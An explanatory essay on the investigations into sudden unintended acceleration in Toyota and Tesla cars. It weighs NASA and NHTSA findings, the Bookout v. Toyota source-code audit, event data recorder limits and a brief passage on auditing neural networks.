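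Toyota supplied records of about 429,000 repairs on nearly 16 million vehicles. About 24,000 of these repairs were on Camrys, and only 404 of those involved trouble codes for the accelerator pedal. NASA counted 249 such repairs in the first 36,000 miles, a typical warranty period. Over the same mileage, owners had reported 305 incidents that would have needed a large throttle opening.

Suppose, using an invented number, that one fault in 50 met the exact conditions for a surge without a code. Then 305 real surges would imply nearly 15,000 other faults that did leave codes. Even if dealers had recorded only a tenth of them, there should have been about 1,500 repairs instead of 249.

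The mileage figures also fit poorly with a pedal fault. Reports of strong acceleration were most common in a car's first 10,000 miles, which matches what Pollard and Sussman had seen in the 1980s. But in cars with sliding contacts, repairs for mismatched pedal signals became more common with mileage during most of the warranty period. If the pedal fault were causing the acceleration, the reports and repairs should have followed a similar pattern.

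The warranty claim rate for throttle units in the Camry was 0.2%. NHTSA compared this with a 2005 investigation of electronic throttle units in Volvos, where the rate had reached about 25%. When Toyota introduced electronic throttles, complaints rose slightly for some models, fell slightly for others, and stayed the same for the rest.

But warranty records leave out most repairs on older cars, and they would miss a first fault in a magnetic sensor if it left no code. To check for such hidden faults, NHTSA reviewed data from 188 Camrys that had magnetic sensors and had been in alleged incidents, and found no sign of either fault. More seriously, the argument applies only to electrical faults in the pedal circuit. A software error that opened the throttle while passing every check would not leave pedal codes, so their scarcity is hardly evidence against it.

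### What did the software analysis cover?

The Camry's program had more than 280,000 lines of code. NASA used several methods to search it:

- Static analysis tools scanned the code for errors without running it.
- SPIN, a model checker, explored the sequences of states that a simplified logical model of the program could reach.
- MATLAB models simulated the throttle-control calculations, and engineers compared the results with a pedal, computer and throttle on a test bench.
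- Timing analysis estimated how long tasks could take in the worst case.

The program kept multiple copies of important throttle values to protect them from corruption. The engineers found no single value whose corruption would cause unintended acceleration, and no other software defect that could open the throttle by itself.

They limited this finding to what they could detect "with the tools utilized during the course of this study". Toyota had written the program to its own coding standard, so the engineers had to supplement the usual automated tools with special ones and manual inspection. They could not observe what was happening inside the engine computer as it ran. The study did not cover faults that depended on very small timing margins. The engineers also had no way to design a test for a software failure that met all the conditions in the fault tree, and the car kept no record of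 the software's state before an incident. Experts for people suing Toyota later re-examined the code and disputed the result.

### Did electrical interference open the throttle?

Some witnesses had suggested that radio waves or electrical noise could disturb the throttle. Engineers exposed the six complaint cars to interference well above the levels used for certification. Some engines slowed or stalled, but radiated interference did not open any throttle.

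Noise applied directly to the wiring did raise engine speed. When engineers injected it into both pedal signals at 500 cycles per second, the engine reached 5,000 rpm in neutral. The effect stopped when they removed the noise. NASA found no source inside the car strong enough to do the same. As with the pair of shorts, the engineers had shown that an artificial disturbance could raise engine speed, but had no evidence that this happened in ordinary use.

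### Floor mats, sticking pedals and 58 crashes

The floor-mat defect was much easier to demonstrate. A loose rubber all-weather mat could hold the accelerator down after the driver had pressed it to the floor. NHTSA opened an investigation in March 2007 because of five complaints, and Toyota recalled 55,000 mats that September. After the 2009 crash near San Diego, Toyota recalled 3.8 million vehicles, mainly to reshape or replace their pedals, and later added 1.1 million more.

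In these incidents, the driver had typically accelerated hard deliberately, often to pass or merge, and the car kept going when they lifted their foot. Some lasted several minutes. NHTSA traced only two fatal crashes to a fault in the vehicle, and in both a mat had trapped the pedal.

The other mechanical defect was in pedals made by the supplier CTS. Friction inside the pedal could make it return slowly or stick. Toyota recalled 2.3 million vehicles for this in January 2010, many of which were also in the floor-mat recall. Sticking pedals generally held the throttle at lower power, and NHTSA identified only one complaint that it believed involved the defect.

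Neither defect explains the most common kind of complaint. Of the Toyota incidents with a known starting speed, 68% began below 15 mph, often as the driver was parking. Drivers typically said the car surged as they braked and the brakes didn't work. NHTSA found that 15 to 44 pounds of force on the brake pedal would hold a stationary Camry at full throttle, as long as the vacuum assistance was working. NASA found no electrical fault in the throttle system that could disable the brakes. As with the Audi, the drivers' account would require a separate brake failure that left no evidence.

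NHTSA also inspected 58 recent crashes in which someone had alleged unintended acceleration, and tried to read each car's event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of speed, pedal and brake data. It reached these conclusions:

| Result | Crashes |
|---|---:|
| No usable recorder data | 6 |
| Not unintended acceleration | 12 |
| Pedal trapped by a floor mat | 1 |
| Pedal misapplication the most likely cause | 39 |

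In 29 of the 39 crashes attributed to pedal misapplication, the recorder showed no braking. In another six, braking began only in about the last second. The accelerator reading was steady or rising in 35. A fault that made the pedal seem pressed might produce similar accelerator readings, so the brake data, which came from the brake-light switch, are more useful. They contradict drivers who said they had been braking throughout. Recorders can be wrong, but NHTSA had compared their readings with separate instruments on a test track.

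This is strong evidence that pedal errors were common, but weaker evidence that electronic faults never happened. Even if electronics had caused one in 20 such incidents, a random sample of 40 would include no electronic failures about 13% of the time. These crashes were also not a random sample, because investigators chose cars that were accessible and had suitable recorders. The recorder in the 2005 Camry did not store data from before a crash, so this evidence doesn't cover the car whose software NASA had examined most closely.

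### "No evidence" and "no cause"

The inquiry's results reached the public in three versions, which differed in strength. The online copy of the U.S. Department of Transportation's press release (2019) quotes the NASA engineer Michael Kirsch as saying that the agency "found no evidence that a malfunction in electronics caused large unintended accelerations". This statement reports what the investigation found and covers only large accelerations, so it is consistent with the jerky behavior caused by the tin whisker.

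In their technical account, Kirsch's team wrote that the lack of proof against the throttle system "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of testing could show that a modern car's electronics and software were free of errors. They still concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings in the complaints.

Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood went further in the same press release: "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." His claim covered every Toyota on the road and even faults that nobody had found. The engineers had specifically said that they couldn't establish that. LaHood did limit his claim to high-speed acceleration, for which trapped pedals were a good alternative explanation, but that doesn't rule out a different cause for an incident outside the known ones.

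In its press release, the U.S. Department of Transportation also wrote that the engineers had found no electronic flaws "capable of" producing large throttle openings. That is hard to reconcile with the two-fault experiments unless "flaw" means a defect already present in cars on the road. The release did not clearly distinguish between the possibility that a fault could open the throttle and evidence that one had done so.

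Toyota's test mileage was too low for a clean result to prove much about a rare failure. The company reported 35 million miles of testing between 2005 and 2010. NASA estimated that drivers typically reported unintended acceleration about once in every 1.4 billion miles. Even if a vehicle fault had caused every report, Toyota's testing would have had only about a 1 in 40 chance of producing an incident. Engineers can improve those odds by deliberately creating the suspected conditions, but only for faults they have thought of.

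### How well does the inquiry answer its critics?

Safety Research & Strategies, a consulting firm that had worked for lawyers suing Toyota, was a prominent critic of the inquiry and maintained that an electronic cause was still possible. Both Toyota and the firm's clients had a stake in the answer, but the main objections to the inquiry can be judged on their merits.

One criticism is that the engineers studied too few cars. This is only partly fair for the hardware, since the six complaint cars covered all three generations of the throttle design, and the engineers compared different types of pedal sensor. The criticism applies better to the software work, which concentrated on the four-cylinder 2005 Camry.

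The investigators also depended on Toyota, which supplied the repair records, the source code and much of the technical information. The owners' complaints, the brake tests and the crash inspections did not come from the company, and they too were evidence against a widespread electronic fault. But the argument from near misses relied almost entirely on Toyota's records.

Tin whiskers are the critics' best physical evidence, because they show that a pedal sensor could fail electronically in a customer's car. Both agencies accepted this but replied that the known failures produced different symptoms from the typical complaint, and that the absence of trouble codes made a harmful second fault unlikely.

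The investigators had no comparable way to rule out a rare software error. NASA never obtained a car that repeatedly surged by itself, so its engineers could not observe the software during a real incident. They could only look for errors in the code and simulate the faults they suspected.

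## What can an audit of source code prove about a single crash?

NASA could not rule out a rare error in the Camry's program. In Bookout v. Toyota, a lawsuit over a fatal crash, engineers working for the plaintiffs had more time with the same code. They found weaknesses that NASA had missed and worked out a specific way the throttle could stick open, but it is much less clear that this happened in the crash.

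In September 2007, Jean Bookout, 76, was leaving a highway in Oklahoma in her 2005 Toyota Camry when, by her account, the brakes would not stop the car. It went down the exit ramp, crossed the road at the bottom and hit an embankment. Her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died of her injuries, and Bookout spent five months recovering. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) reports that Bookout had applied the parking brake, and that the skid marks measured 150 feet from the right rear tire and 25 feet from the left. According to *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Koopman, 2014), Toyota argued that she had pumped the wrong pedal.

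*Toyota's killer firmware* (Dunn, 2013) reports that Toyota lost the case on October 24, 2013. The jury awarded $3 million and found that the company had acted with "reckless disregard". Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could set punitive damages, so no appeal court reviewed the expert evidence. According to *Toyota Case* (Yoshida, 2013), of several hundred such lawsuits, this was the first in which a jury heard extensive testimony from specialists in embedded systems, the computers built into machines.

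The plaintiffs' lawyer Graham Esdale thought the verdict rested partly on the skid marks, which he said showed that Bookout was braking. No software error could have falsified them. Ladkin (2013) notes in *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota* that the court could not establish what had made the marks, though Toyota neither disproved that it was the parking brake nor offered a plausible alternative. The marks are good evidence that Bookout was trying to stop, but poor evidence of which pedal she was pressing. Even if she did use the parking brake, a driver who is pressing the accelerator by mistake and thinks the brakes have failed also has good reason to use it.

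### Eighteen months in a locked room

Lawyers for people suing Toyota hired Michael Barr, an embedded-software engineer, in 2011 (*An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, Barr, 2013). According to a copy of his account posted by Benjaminson (2014), a team of seven started work in January 2012. They worked in a guarded room in Maryland with five cubicles. Nobody could carry paper in or out, and the guards banned belts and watches.

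According to *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides Barr showed the jury, the team had about 18 months with the code for several Toyota models from 2002 to 2010. The team also read the program that the supplier Denso had written for the monitor chip, the second processor that checks the first. Toyota had no copy of that source code, and NASA had not received it.

Barr concentrated on how the Camry's computer protected its memory. A computer stores values as bits, which are ones and zeros. An electrical disturbance can change a bit, and a software error can wrongly overwrite a value. Toyota kept second copies of many values, but Barr found none for two important items, the target angle for the throttle and the operating system's list of running tasks. The memory also lacked circuits to detect and correct changed bits, although Toyota had told NASA they were there.

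Barr also examined the stack, the memory where a program keeps temporary data while one function calls another. If the calls go too deep, the data run over into neighboring memory, which is called a stack overflow. Toyota had told NASA that the program used at most 41% of its stack. Barr calculated 94%, which leaves about 250 of the 4,096 bytes free. Toyota had left out about 350 functions and the space the operating system needs when it switches between tasks.

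Barr's figure of 94% for how full the stack could get was short of an overflow, but it left out recursion, in which a function calls itself and uses more of the stack each time. Including recursion gave him a good argument that the stack could overflow and that Toyota had misjudged the margin, but he had no recording of an overflow in a car on the road. The same is true of the five other kinds of memory-corrupting defect he reported finding, including race conditions, in which two tasks change the same data at nearly the same time and the result depends on which gets there first.

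### From one bit to a stuck throttle

The program divided its work among 24 tasks that were all meant to run continuously. The court kept the name of one task secret, so everyone at the trial called it Task X. According to Safety Research & Strategies, Barr nicknamed it "the kitchen-sink" task because it did so many jobs. It read the accelerator pedal, calculated the throttle angle and handled cruise control. It also ran the five fail-safe modes that NASA had described and most of the functions that stored trouble codes.

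Barr proposed this sequence:

1. A memory error changes the bit that marks Task X as active.
2. The operating system stops running Task X. Programmers call this the death of the task. The other tasks carry on, so the engine still gets fuel and sparks.
3. Nothing updates the throttle command any more. A different task controls the throttle motor, and it holds the throttle at the last angle commanded.
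4. The fail-safes in Task X have stopped along with it, and the computer probably stores no trouble code.
5. The driver pumps the brakes against an open throttle, uses up their vacuum assistance and cannot stop the car.

This would explain why an inspection afterwards found nothing. Restarting the car restarts Task X, and the engine works normally.

The sequence also shows what NASA's engineers may have missed when they found no single value whose corruption would cause unintended acceleration. While Task X is running, it recalculates the throttle command every eight milliseconds, so a corrupted command lasts no longer than that. If an error stops Task X, nothing corrects the command.

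Two safeguards remained outside Task X. One was a watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts the processor unless it regularly receives a signal from the software. A well-designed program sends that signal only if every task is running properly. Toyota's program sent it from a routine that kept running even when most of the tasks had stopped. The other safeguard was the brake echo check on the monitor chip. If Task X had stopped and the driver then pressed or released the brake, the chip would detect that the main processor had not registered the change. It would close the throttle to idle after about 0.2 seconds and stall the engine about three seconds later.

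Toyota's expert called the brake echo check a designed fail-safe. Barr replied that nobody would deliberately design a fail-safe that waits for the driver to act and might require them to take a foot off the brake in an emergency. He suggested a simple rule, which the chip had room for, that would restart the main processor if the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. At speed, a restart would cause only a brief drop in engine revs. His criticism of the design is persuasive, but the check could still have worked in Bookout's car.

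### What the vehicle tests reproduced

The plaintiffs' engineers tested the theory by fault injection, causing a fault on purpose to see what follows. They modified Camrys so they could change the relevant bits and stop individual tasks.

In one test, testers stopped Task X while cruise control was accelerating the car toward a set speed of 68 mph. The throttle stayed open and the car went past 90 mph. No fail-safe intervened during about 30 seconds of acceleration. In another test, at around 45 mph, the driver's foot was already on the brake when Task X stopped. Pressing the accelerator no longer had any effect, and the brake echo check did nothing until the driver's foot came completely off the brake.

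Barr also listed what happened when the engineers stopped each task by itself. For 15 of the 24 tasks, the system failed in at least one test to detect that the task had stopped. Task X was not among the 15. When it stopped, the brake echo check cut the throttle and stalled the engine, provided that the brake signal changed.

The tests establish general causation for one step. If Task X stops while the throttle is open, the throttle can stay open, under some conditions for a long time. The tests did not show a memory error arising by itself and stopping Task X, and they did not reproduce the crash. Reproducing it would have required the throttle to stay open after the driver moved her foot from the accelerator to the brake, but Barr acknowledged in court that the brake echo check had intervened when the engineers tried that movement.

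He replied that the tests covered a tiny part of what could go wrong. Each of the 24 tasks can be running or stopped, which gives 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, combinations, and each task can stop in thousands of different circumstances. But the large number of untested combinations is not evidence that one of them caused this crash.

### Koopman's case against the design

Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, testified about how Toyota had designed the system, but he had not read the source code. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013) shows that a federal judge handling related lawsuits had allowed only 12 of the plaintiffs' experts to see the code, and that Toyota opposed adding more. Koopman said he often reviewed designs without seeing code, because in most of his safety reviews nobody had written it yet.

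Koopman's main concept was the fault containment region, a part of a computer that faults cannot spread into or out of. A safe design needs at least two, each with its own inputs, so that one can catch the other's mistakes. The Camry had two processors, but they shared the converter that turned the sensors' voltages into numbers, and the fail-safes ran on the same processors as the calculations they were checking. Koopman therefore counted the two chips as one region, and he saw no reason to trust a processor's check once that processor had miscalculated.

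NASA's fault tree required several things to go wrong together, which is less reassuring if one error can cause more than one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the throttle calculation goes wrong once in a million hours and that its check fails in one of every thousand cases. A dangerous failure happens once in a billion hours if the two failures are independent, but it may happen nearly as often as once in a million hours if the same memory error can cause both.

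Koopman also thought that Toyota's road tests were far too short to reveal rare faults, as NASA's mileage figures had suggested. He said some faults are impractical to reproduce even when engineers have the faulty machine. His friends in the compressor business, for example, would run a compressor that kept failing for its owner and see nothing wrong for weeks.

Koopman's estimate of the number of bugs is weaker. Carmakers use a set of rules called MISRA-C to avoid risky practices when programming in C. NASA had checked 35 of the rules and found 7,134 violations, while Barr checked a fuller set and found 81,514. A paper by a Toyota engineer suggested that there is about one major bug for every 30 violations, so Koopman divided 81,514 by 30 and got 2,717. He presented this as evidence that there were far more than ten bugs, not as an exact count.

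But that would be one major bug for roughly every 100 lines of a program that ran in a great many cars without obvious trouble. Either the ratio does not apply to this program, or most such bugs hardly ever matter to a driver. Barr's other measures have the same limitation. The program had more than 11,000 global variables, which any part of the software can change, and 67 functions that were, by a common industry measure, too complex to test properly. These features make hidden errors more likely and could reasonably raise an investigator's initial odds of a software fault, but they are the same in every 2005 Camry with this program, including those that never crashed.

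### Where was the driver's foot?

To connect the code to the crash, the Task X theory has to fit what Bookout did. She said in her deposition that she had braked to slow down for the exit. Barr agreed that she had slowed successfully, and put the start of the acceleration somewhere on the ramp, which was about a thousand feet long. There are three simple possibilities for where her foot was when Task X stopped, if she did not press the wrong pedal:

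| Foot when Task X stopped | Throttle at that moment | What should happen when she brakes |
|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator | Open | The brake echo check closes the throttle in about 0.2 seconds |
| On the brake | At idle, because she had already released the accelerator | The brakes stop the car |
| On neither pedal | At idle, unless Task X stopped within milliseconds of her lifting her foot | The brakes stop the car |

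In all three, the car should have stopped. The theory therefore needs something more than the death of Task X.

A second memory error may have changed the throttle command. Barr argued that a single event could do both kinds of damage, because memory corruptions are "like ricocheting bullets". This can happen in principle, but he did not identify a bug that damaged both places. He also said that the brake echo check was not fully reliable, though in every test described at the trial it had worked once the brake signal changed.

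Alternatively, the throttle may have been open while the brake was already pressed, as in the test at 45 mph. A driver could produce that condition by pressing both pedals, which would be pedal misapplication. The driver's mistake and the software fault would then both be but-for causes. Barr's account excluded this combination. According to Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013), he told the court definitively that there had been no pedal misapplication.

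His slides gave four reasons for blaming the software in this particular crash:

- Another expert had calculated that the car should have stopped sooner if the throttle had been closed.
- Schwarz had described an alert driver using the brakes.
- Photographs showed no sign that a floor mat had trapped the pedal.
- Inspections found no mechanical fault.

The first reason is evidence that the throttle was open, but a foot on the accelerator would also open it. The third and fourth rule out other mechanical explanations but don't help to choose between software and driver. Only the second bears directly on that choice, and its value depends on whether a frightened passenger could tell which pedal the driver was pressing. Barr concluded largely by elimination that a software fault was more likely than not. NHTSA had used the same kind of argument to blame drivers in the 1980s, and it has the same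 weakness here.

Barr acknowledged in the slides that he could not identify the specific defects with complete certainty, and he blamed Toyota for a design that "deletes" the evidence. The missing evidence doesn't favor either explanation. The design may still be a good reason to criticize Toyota, and courts have to decide who should lose when a maker's design leaves no evidence.

Engineers on System Safety, a mailing list for specialists, were divided soon after the verdict. Raftery (2013), in *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, thought Barr had proved the code was poor but was not convinced that it had anything to do with the crash. Raftery also wrote that the crash recorder showed the accelerator pressed and the brake released. He gave no source, and the claim is doubtful because NHTSA had found that the 2005 Camry's recorder stored no pre-crash data.

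In *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, Ladkin (2013) noticed that the published transcript contained Barr's evidence but none from Toyota's experts. He asked what Toyota's lawyers could have done once Barr had found faults that allowed unintended acceleration, since they would have had to prove that those faults stayed inactive on one particular day. A week later, he wrote that Barr's scenario was consistent with the crash, which is "obviously not" the same as having caused it. He still found the scenario plausible, and doubted that anyone could do better with so much unknown.

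Ladkin's first point seems right, but the second is a little too favorable to the theory. Barr's scenario fits an open throttle and the absence of trouble codes, but the position of the driver's foot is hard to explain without further assumptions. The audit makes it much harder to rule out software as the cause of the crash, but it doesn't show that a software fault was the more likely cause.

### A breath test whose results could be checked

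New Jersey's supreme court had faced a similar problem with a machine that measures alcohol in a driver's breath. In State v. Chun, decided in 2008, drivers charged with drunk driving challenged the Alcotest 7110, made by Dräger. The court allowed a review of the source code, and each side hired a software company to do it. The drivers' reviewers criticized the program for ignoring industry standards and reported thousands of possible errors. Dräger's reviewers thought the program did its job.

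The court asked whether the flaws changed the results, and did not accept that untidy code made every reading unreliable. But reviewers on both sides agreed that the program contained a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes more data than the space set aside for it can hold. When the first two breath samples differed too much and the police took a third, this error could make the machine report the wrong figure. The court ordered a correction to the program and a fresh calculation in cases with a third sample. It accepted the machine as generally reliable, subject to these and other conditions.

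The Alcotest printed the individual breath readings, so people could redo the arithmetic for a particular driver and see whether the error had made a difference. Barr had reported a buffer overflow in the Camry's program too, but Bookout's car left no record of the pedal signals, the throttle command or the state of Task X. Without those records, nobody could do the same check for her crash, even with a perfectly understood bug.

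### When an audit can settle something

An audit is most informative when it examines the exact version of the program that was installed. Results for one Toyota may not apply to another. Barr found that the cheaper 2005 Corolla, unlike the Camry, monitored its stack while running, and that the 2005 Prius had a better watchdog.

The auditors also need the hardware and the build tools, the software that turns source code into the program that runs. With the build tools they can check that the code they are reading produces the program in the car, and see where that program puts each value in memory. Without an independent check of the hardware, they could read the code correctly and still be wrong about whether the computer would catch a changed bit. NASA's engineers made this mistake about error correction.

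Records of earlier bugs can show whether a fault has happened in real use. Barr reported that Toyota had no system for tracking bugs, so there was no central list to search for earlier cases in which Task X had stopped running. The lack of a list doesn't show whether there were many such failures or none. By contrast, records of known errors became important evidence in the British litigation over the Post Office's Horizon accounting system.

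Auditors should also use what they read in the code to run tests of their own choosing. Given the 94% figure for the stack, for example, they could fill the stack as far as normal driving can and see whether it overflows and stops Task X. Changing the bit directly skips this step, so it shows what follows from the error but not how often the error happens.

Most of all, the suspected fault should have an effect that a driver's mistake would not, and that somebody can check outside the suspect computer. If Bookout was braking hard against an open throttle, heat might have damaged her brakes, as it did in the 2009 crash near San Diego. A thousand feet of ramp may have been too short for that, in which case undamaged brakes would prove little. Better evidence would have been a camera showing her brake lights, or a witness who heard the engine stall when she took her foot off the brake. After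 Task X stops, the brake echo check should stall the engine at that moment.

### When there is no code to read

Many newer systems leave their main decisions to a neural network, which calculates an output by combining its inputs with a very large number of numerical weights. A training process, not a developer, sets these weights, adjusting them until the network does well on examples. An auditor can read every weight but will not find a line of code that makes a car brake or an AI agent delete a database. The network may also do something harmful without containing anything a programmer would recognize as a bug.

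Much of what Barr did therefore has no direct equivalent for a neural network. No coding rules apply to its weights, and it has no functions that an auditor could search for a missing check. Researchers can change values inside a network and see how its output changes, which resembles fault injection, but they usually cannot fully explain why it chose one action over another. Auditors can still read the ordinary code around the network, which determines what information the network receives, which tools it can use and what happens to its output.

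Koopman's approach works better for neural networks because it never depended on reading the source code. An auditor can still ask whether a single wrong output could cause harm, and whether an independent part of the system would stop it. For a particular failure, the best substitute for reading the program is to run the same version of the network on the same inputs, which is possible only if someone saved both.

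## Can a recording made by the suspect system settle the dispute?

Jean Bookout's Camry kept no data from the seconds before its crash, but most newer cars have an event data recorder that stores such data. When a driver's account conflicts with the recorded data, investigators usually believe the data, and they are usually right to. But people can misread an accurate record, and a fault that makes a car accelerate might also cause the recorder to store a false pedal reading.

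### From the pedal to the printout

An event data recorder is normally part of the computer that controls the airbags. It copies values that the car's other computers send over a shared network, and has no sensor of its own on the pedals. In Toyotas from around 2009, according to NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2015), the recorder copied the latest values for the accelerator sensor, brake switch, engine speed and road speed into temporary memory once a second. If the car then decelerated at about 2 g, as in a crash, the recorder saved them. An investigator later used a separate program to turn the saved data into a report.

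The figures in such a report are less exact than they look. A driver can press and release the accelerator between two samples without the recorder registering it, and NHTSA's tests in 2010 showed Toyota recorders missing presses in this way. Some values are also out of date when the recorder copies them. The network updated the brake signal immediately but the accelerator reading only about every half second, so two figures in the same row can come from different moments. The recorder also rounded engine speed down to a multiple of 400 rpm, so "400" could mean anything from 400 to 799.

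Tesla's Model 3 keeps two records, a crash recorder and a log that it writes as it drives. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021) gives their limits for road speed, which are set beside Toyota's here:

| Record | Readings per second | Longest delay | Smallest step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Toyota crash recorder | 1 | about 500 ms | 2 km/h (1.2 mph) |
| Model 3 crash recorder | 5 | about 200 ms | 1 mph |
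| Model 3 log | 1 | about 10 ms | 0.05 mph |

### Two readings of one parking accident

In February 2015, a 2009 Lexus ES350, which is made by Toyota, accelerated as its driver was parking. It crossed a sidewalk and ended up in some bushes and a fence. She said that the engine roared while she was coasting into the space, before she touched the brake, and that the brake then did nothing. Her husband, Gopal Raghavan, who has a doctorate in electrical engineering, studied the recorder data and petitioned NHTSA to investigate. This is the whole record:

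| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Brake | Accelerator sensor (volts) | Engine (rpm) |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 4.6 | 3.7 | Off | 0.78 | 400 |
| 3.6 | 3.7 | Off | 0.78 | 400 |
| 2.6 | 3.7 | Off | 0.78 | 400 |
| 1.6 | 3.7 | Off | 0.78 | 800 |
| 0.6 | 5.0 | Off | 2.38 | 1,600 |
| 0 | 8.7 | On | 0.78 | 1,600 |

Raghavan noticed that 1.6 seconds before impact, the engine speed had already doubled while the accelerator was still at its resting voltage. He also found two other Toyotas that had been coasting at exactly 3.7 mph before they surged, which he called "a strong signature of a common issue". He suggested that the accelerator's later jump to 2.38 volts was electrical noise or a calculation error in the car.

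NHTSA answered the first two points convincingly. Because of the rounding, an increase from 799 to 800 rpm would appear as a doubling. This engine normally idled at about 600 rpm in gear, and at 700 to 800 with the air conditioning on or the driver steering. The accelerator reading could also lag behind the engine speed, so the engine may already have been responding to a press that the recorder had not yet picked up. The matching speeds also came from rounding. The recorder stored any speed from 6.0 to 7.9 km/h as 6 km/h, or 3.7 mph, and most people park at about that speed.

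The 2.38-volt reading, which corresponds to a pedal pressed 71% of the way down, still has to be explained. NHTSA attributed it to the driver pressing the pedal. In response to the theory that noise caused the reading, the agency said that the pedal has two sensors and that NASA had already examined this possibility. Noise on only one sensor should indeed have caused a mismatch that the engine computer would detect. But the recorder stored only one sensor's voltage, so its data can't show whether the two agreed.

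The record from the second car, a 2010 Corolla, is less helpful to NHTSA. It shows the car speeding up from 5 to 7.5 mph in the last 0.8 seconds, with no accelerator press at that point. The agency's test engineers showed that a press between two samples could produce the same figures, and they drove the car for more than 2,000 miles without finding a problem. Their explanation is plausible, but it assumes a press that the recorder did not capture. Someone who already suspected the electronics could attribute the same figures to an electronic fault.

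There were two printouts of the stored data from the third car, a 2009 Camry that drove into a hair salon. Raghavan used the first, in which Toyota's early software reduced the accelerator voltage to "off", "middle" or "full". It showed "off" until the last second of the recording. A later version of the software gave the actual voltages, which varied slightly throughout, so NHTSA concluded that the driver had been pressing the pedal by varying amounts the whole time. But the Camry's recorded speed rose from 3.7 to 9.9 mph between two samples with nearly resting voltages, so NHTSA's explanation also depends on a pedal press that the recorder missed.

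The brake readings are stronger evidence. The Camry's driver said his foot was on the brake, but the brake signal, which has no refresh delay, was off in all six samples. In the Lexus, the brake signal was off 0.6 seconds before impact and on at impact, which fits the driver's statement that the car surged before she braked. Her account conflicts with the record only on whether she had pressed the accelerator.

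NHTSA also argued that all three surges began just when the driver should have started braking, a pattern it had seen in such cases since 1978. One would expect this pattern from pedal errors, but also from a fault that parking itself sets off, for example through the electrical load of steering at low speed. NHTSA denied the petition in August 2015 but said that the denial was not a finding that no defect existed.

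### The Tesla crashes

In December 2019, Brian Sparks petitioned NHTSA to recall every Tesla Model S, Model X and Model 3. He eventually cited 232 complaints, 203 of which reported crashes. Investigators added 14 more crashes and obtained data from a recorder, log or video for 118 of the 217 total. They classified six of the 217 crashes as something other than sudden unintended acceleration. Of the rest, 86% happened in parking lots, driveways and similar places.

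According to NHTSA, the data consistently indicated pedal errors:

- In 97% of the crashes, the accelerator reading reached 85% or more.
- In 97%, the driver began the hardest press within two seconds of the collision.
- In 90%, there was no braking, and in the other 10% it began less than a second before impact.

The investigators found no case in which the motor drove the car without a matching accelerator reading. About half of the crashes happened in the driver's first six months with the car. Complaints about older cars had similarly been concentrated at low mileage. Of 204 cars whose repair histories NHTSA requested, two had a relevant fault. In one, the motor had lost power instead of surging. In the other, the driver's foot had apparently damaged the pedal sensor during the crash, and the car cut the motor's power within 0.04 seconds of detecting the damage.

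NHTSA denied the petition in January 2021, concluding that pedal misapplication had caused the crashes in the complaints. It had recordings of only a little over half of those crashes. The unrecorded crashes happened in similar places, so they probably had similar causes, but that is an inference from the recorded ones.

One of the recorded crashes shows the value and limits of a second record. In May 2019, a Model 3 hit the stone pillar between two garage doors. The driver said she had stopped and was waiting for a door to open. The log showed the accelerator going from 0% to 88% in about a second, returning to 0% about 0.9 seconds before impact, and the brake coming on half a second later. The crash recorder did not record any braking. NHTSA found no other crash where this had happened, and Tesla did not explain the omission, saying it needed an original copy of the recorder report.

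The printed report also had the sign of the acceleration reversed, so the car seemed to be slowing down when it was speeding up. Tesla confirmed that its reading software had made this error in Model 3 reports and corrected it. Before that, Ronald Belt, who also wrote the dissenting paper on the Audi, had used the reversed figures to propose that a faulty brake-light switch had made the brake pedal act as an accelerator. Comparing the acceleration with the speed in the same report could have revealed the contradiction.

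Video from the car's front camera showed that the car surged forward in the turn and never stopped, contrary to the driver's account. But the camera did not show her feet, and neither the log nor the recorder could independently confirm the other's accelerator pedal reading, because both got it from the same converters in the drive unit, which turn the sensor voltages into numbers. NHTSA wrote, when it rejected Belt's theory, that there was no other source for the accelerator data.

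### One voltage dip, two false records

In *Tesla Model 3 Susceptibility to Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (2023), Belt next argued that one brief electrical disturbance affecting those converters could make a car accelerate and also make both records show a pressed pedal. He asked NHTSA to reopen the case it had closed in 2021.

The Model 3's two pedal sensors do not go down to zero volts when the driver's foot is off the accelerator. They produce about 0.68 and 0.34 volts, rising to 4 and 2 volts when the pedal is fully down. Belt believes that the car calibrates its converters by measuring a reference voltage of 1.65 volts, and then corrects the pedal signals like this:

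corrected pedal voltage = sensor voltage × (1.65 ÷ measured reference voltage)

Normally the fraction is close to 1. But suppose that the power-steering motor suddenly draws a large current during a slow turn, and the car's 12-volt supply drops for a few hundred millionths of a second. If the converters happen to measure the reference during that dip, the fraction becomes too large, and the car multiplies every pedal reading by it until the next calibration. Belt calculated what would happen with the pedal released:

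| Measured reference (volts) | Multiplier | First sensor after correction (volts) | Apparent pedal position |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.65 | 1 | 0.68 | 0% |
| 0.825 | 2 | 1.36 | 20% |
| 0.55 | 3 | 2.04 | 40% |
| 0.33 | 5 | 3.40 | 80% |
| 0.281 | 5.88 | 4.00 | 100% |

The second sensor's signal would increase by the same factor, so it would still be half the first. The car checks this ratio to detect a broken sensor, so the false readings would pass the check. The car would then send the wrong pedal position to the motor control, the log and the crash recorder. The second sensor doesn't protect against this error because both sensors share a calibration. Koopman had made the same criticism of Toyota's two processors, which shared a converter.

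The theory is coherent, but much of it is guesswork. Belt worked from measurements that electronics enthusiasts had made on salvaged Tesla motors, and he had not seen Tesla's software. He inferred the purpose of the 1.65-volt signal from its connections and the chip maker's documents. The theory also requires the dip to reach the reference through a voltage regulator without lowering the pedal signals that the converters measure.

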